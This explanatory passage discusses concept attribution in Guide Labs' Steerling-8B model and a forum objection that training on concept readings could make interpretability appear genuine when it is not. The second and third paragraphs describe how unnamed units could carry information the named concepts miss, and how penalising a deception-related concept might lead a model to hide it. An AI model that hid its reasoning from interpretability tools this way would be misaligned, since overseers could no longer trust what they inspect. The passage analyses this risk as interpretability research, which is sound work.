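Steerling-8B has concept labels, but a sceptical reader raised a different worry in a forum post about Guide Labs' release of the model. The reader called its concept loss an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. The reader's concern was that the model could learn to produce the expected readings and appear interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions".

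This objection applies to a network with an auxiliary concept loss. Its concept outputs branch off from the path to the answer, so training can make them perfect without changing how the network reaches the answer. In Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues instead put the concept layer between the backbone and the output head. A named concept that adds to the logit of the token "lease" therefore has a causal effect, because removing it while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by the amount it added.

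That reply answers the claim that the concepts have no effect, but most of the decision could still come from elsewhere, because the named concepts share the path with over 100,000 unnamed ones and a residual. Training can even encourage this. If a missing label has pushed the tenancy unit down, the language model still has to predict "lease". The unnamed units can supply the missing information, and the reconstruction loss trains them to do so. A person checking the tenancy unit would then see little sign of tenancy, even though the model was using it.

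The concept loss rewards readings that match the annotator's labels, which is different from penalising a concept because people dislike what it reveals. If a developer trained the model to keep the reading for an unwelcome concept low, such as one related to deception, the easiest solution might be to express the same content through unnamed units. The forum reader's concern would be much more serious in that case.

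Exact attribution shows how much each value added to a logit or species score, and how that score would change if someone edited only that value. These contributions need careful interpretation because the model's probabilities depend on the differences between logits. A concept that raised every token's logit by 3 would contribute 3 to "lease" without changing any probability. An explanation of why a bird model chose "crow" over "raven" should therefore give the difference between a concept's contributions to the two scores.

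Attribution doesn't show what in the image made a concept's value high. "Tail is black" may add two points to the crow's score even though a branch hides the tail and the unit is responding to the breast. Finding this out requires hiding or recolouring the tail, or testing the model on birds with combinations of features that were absent from the training photographs.
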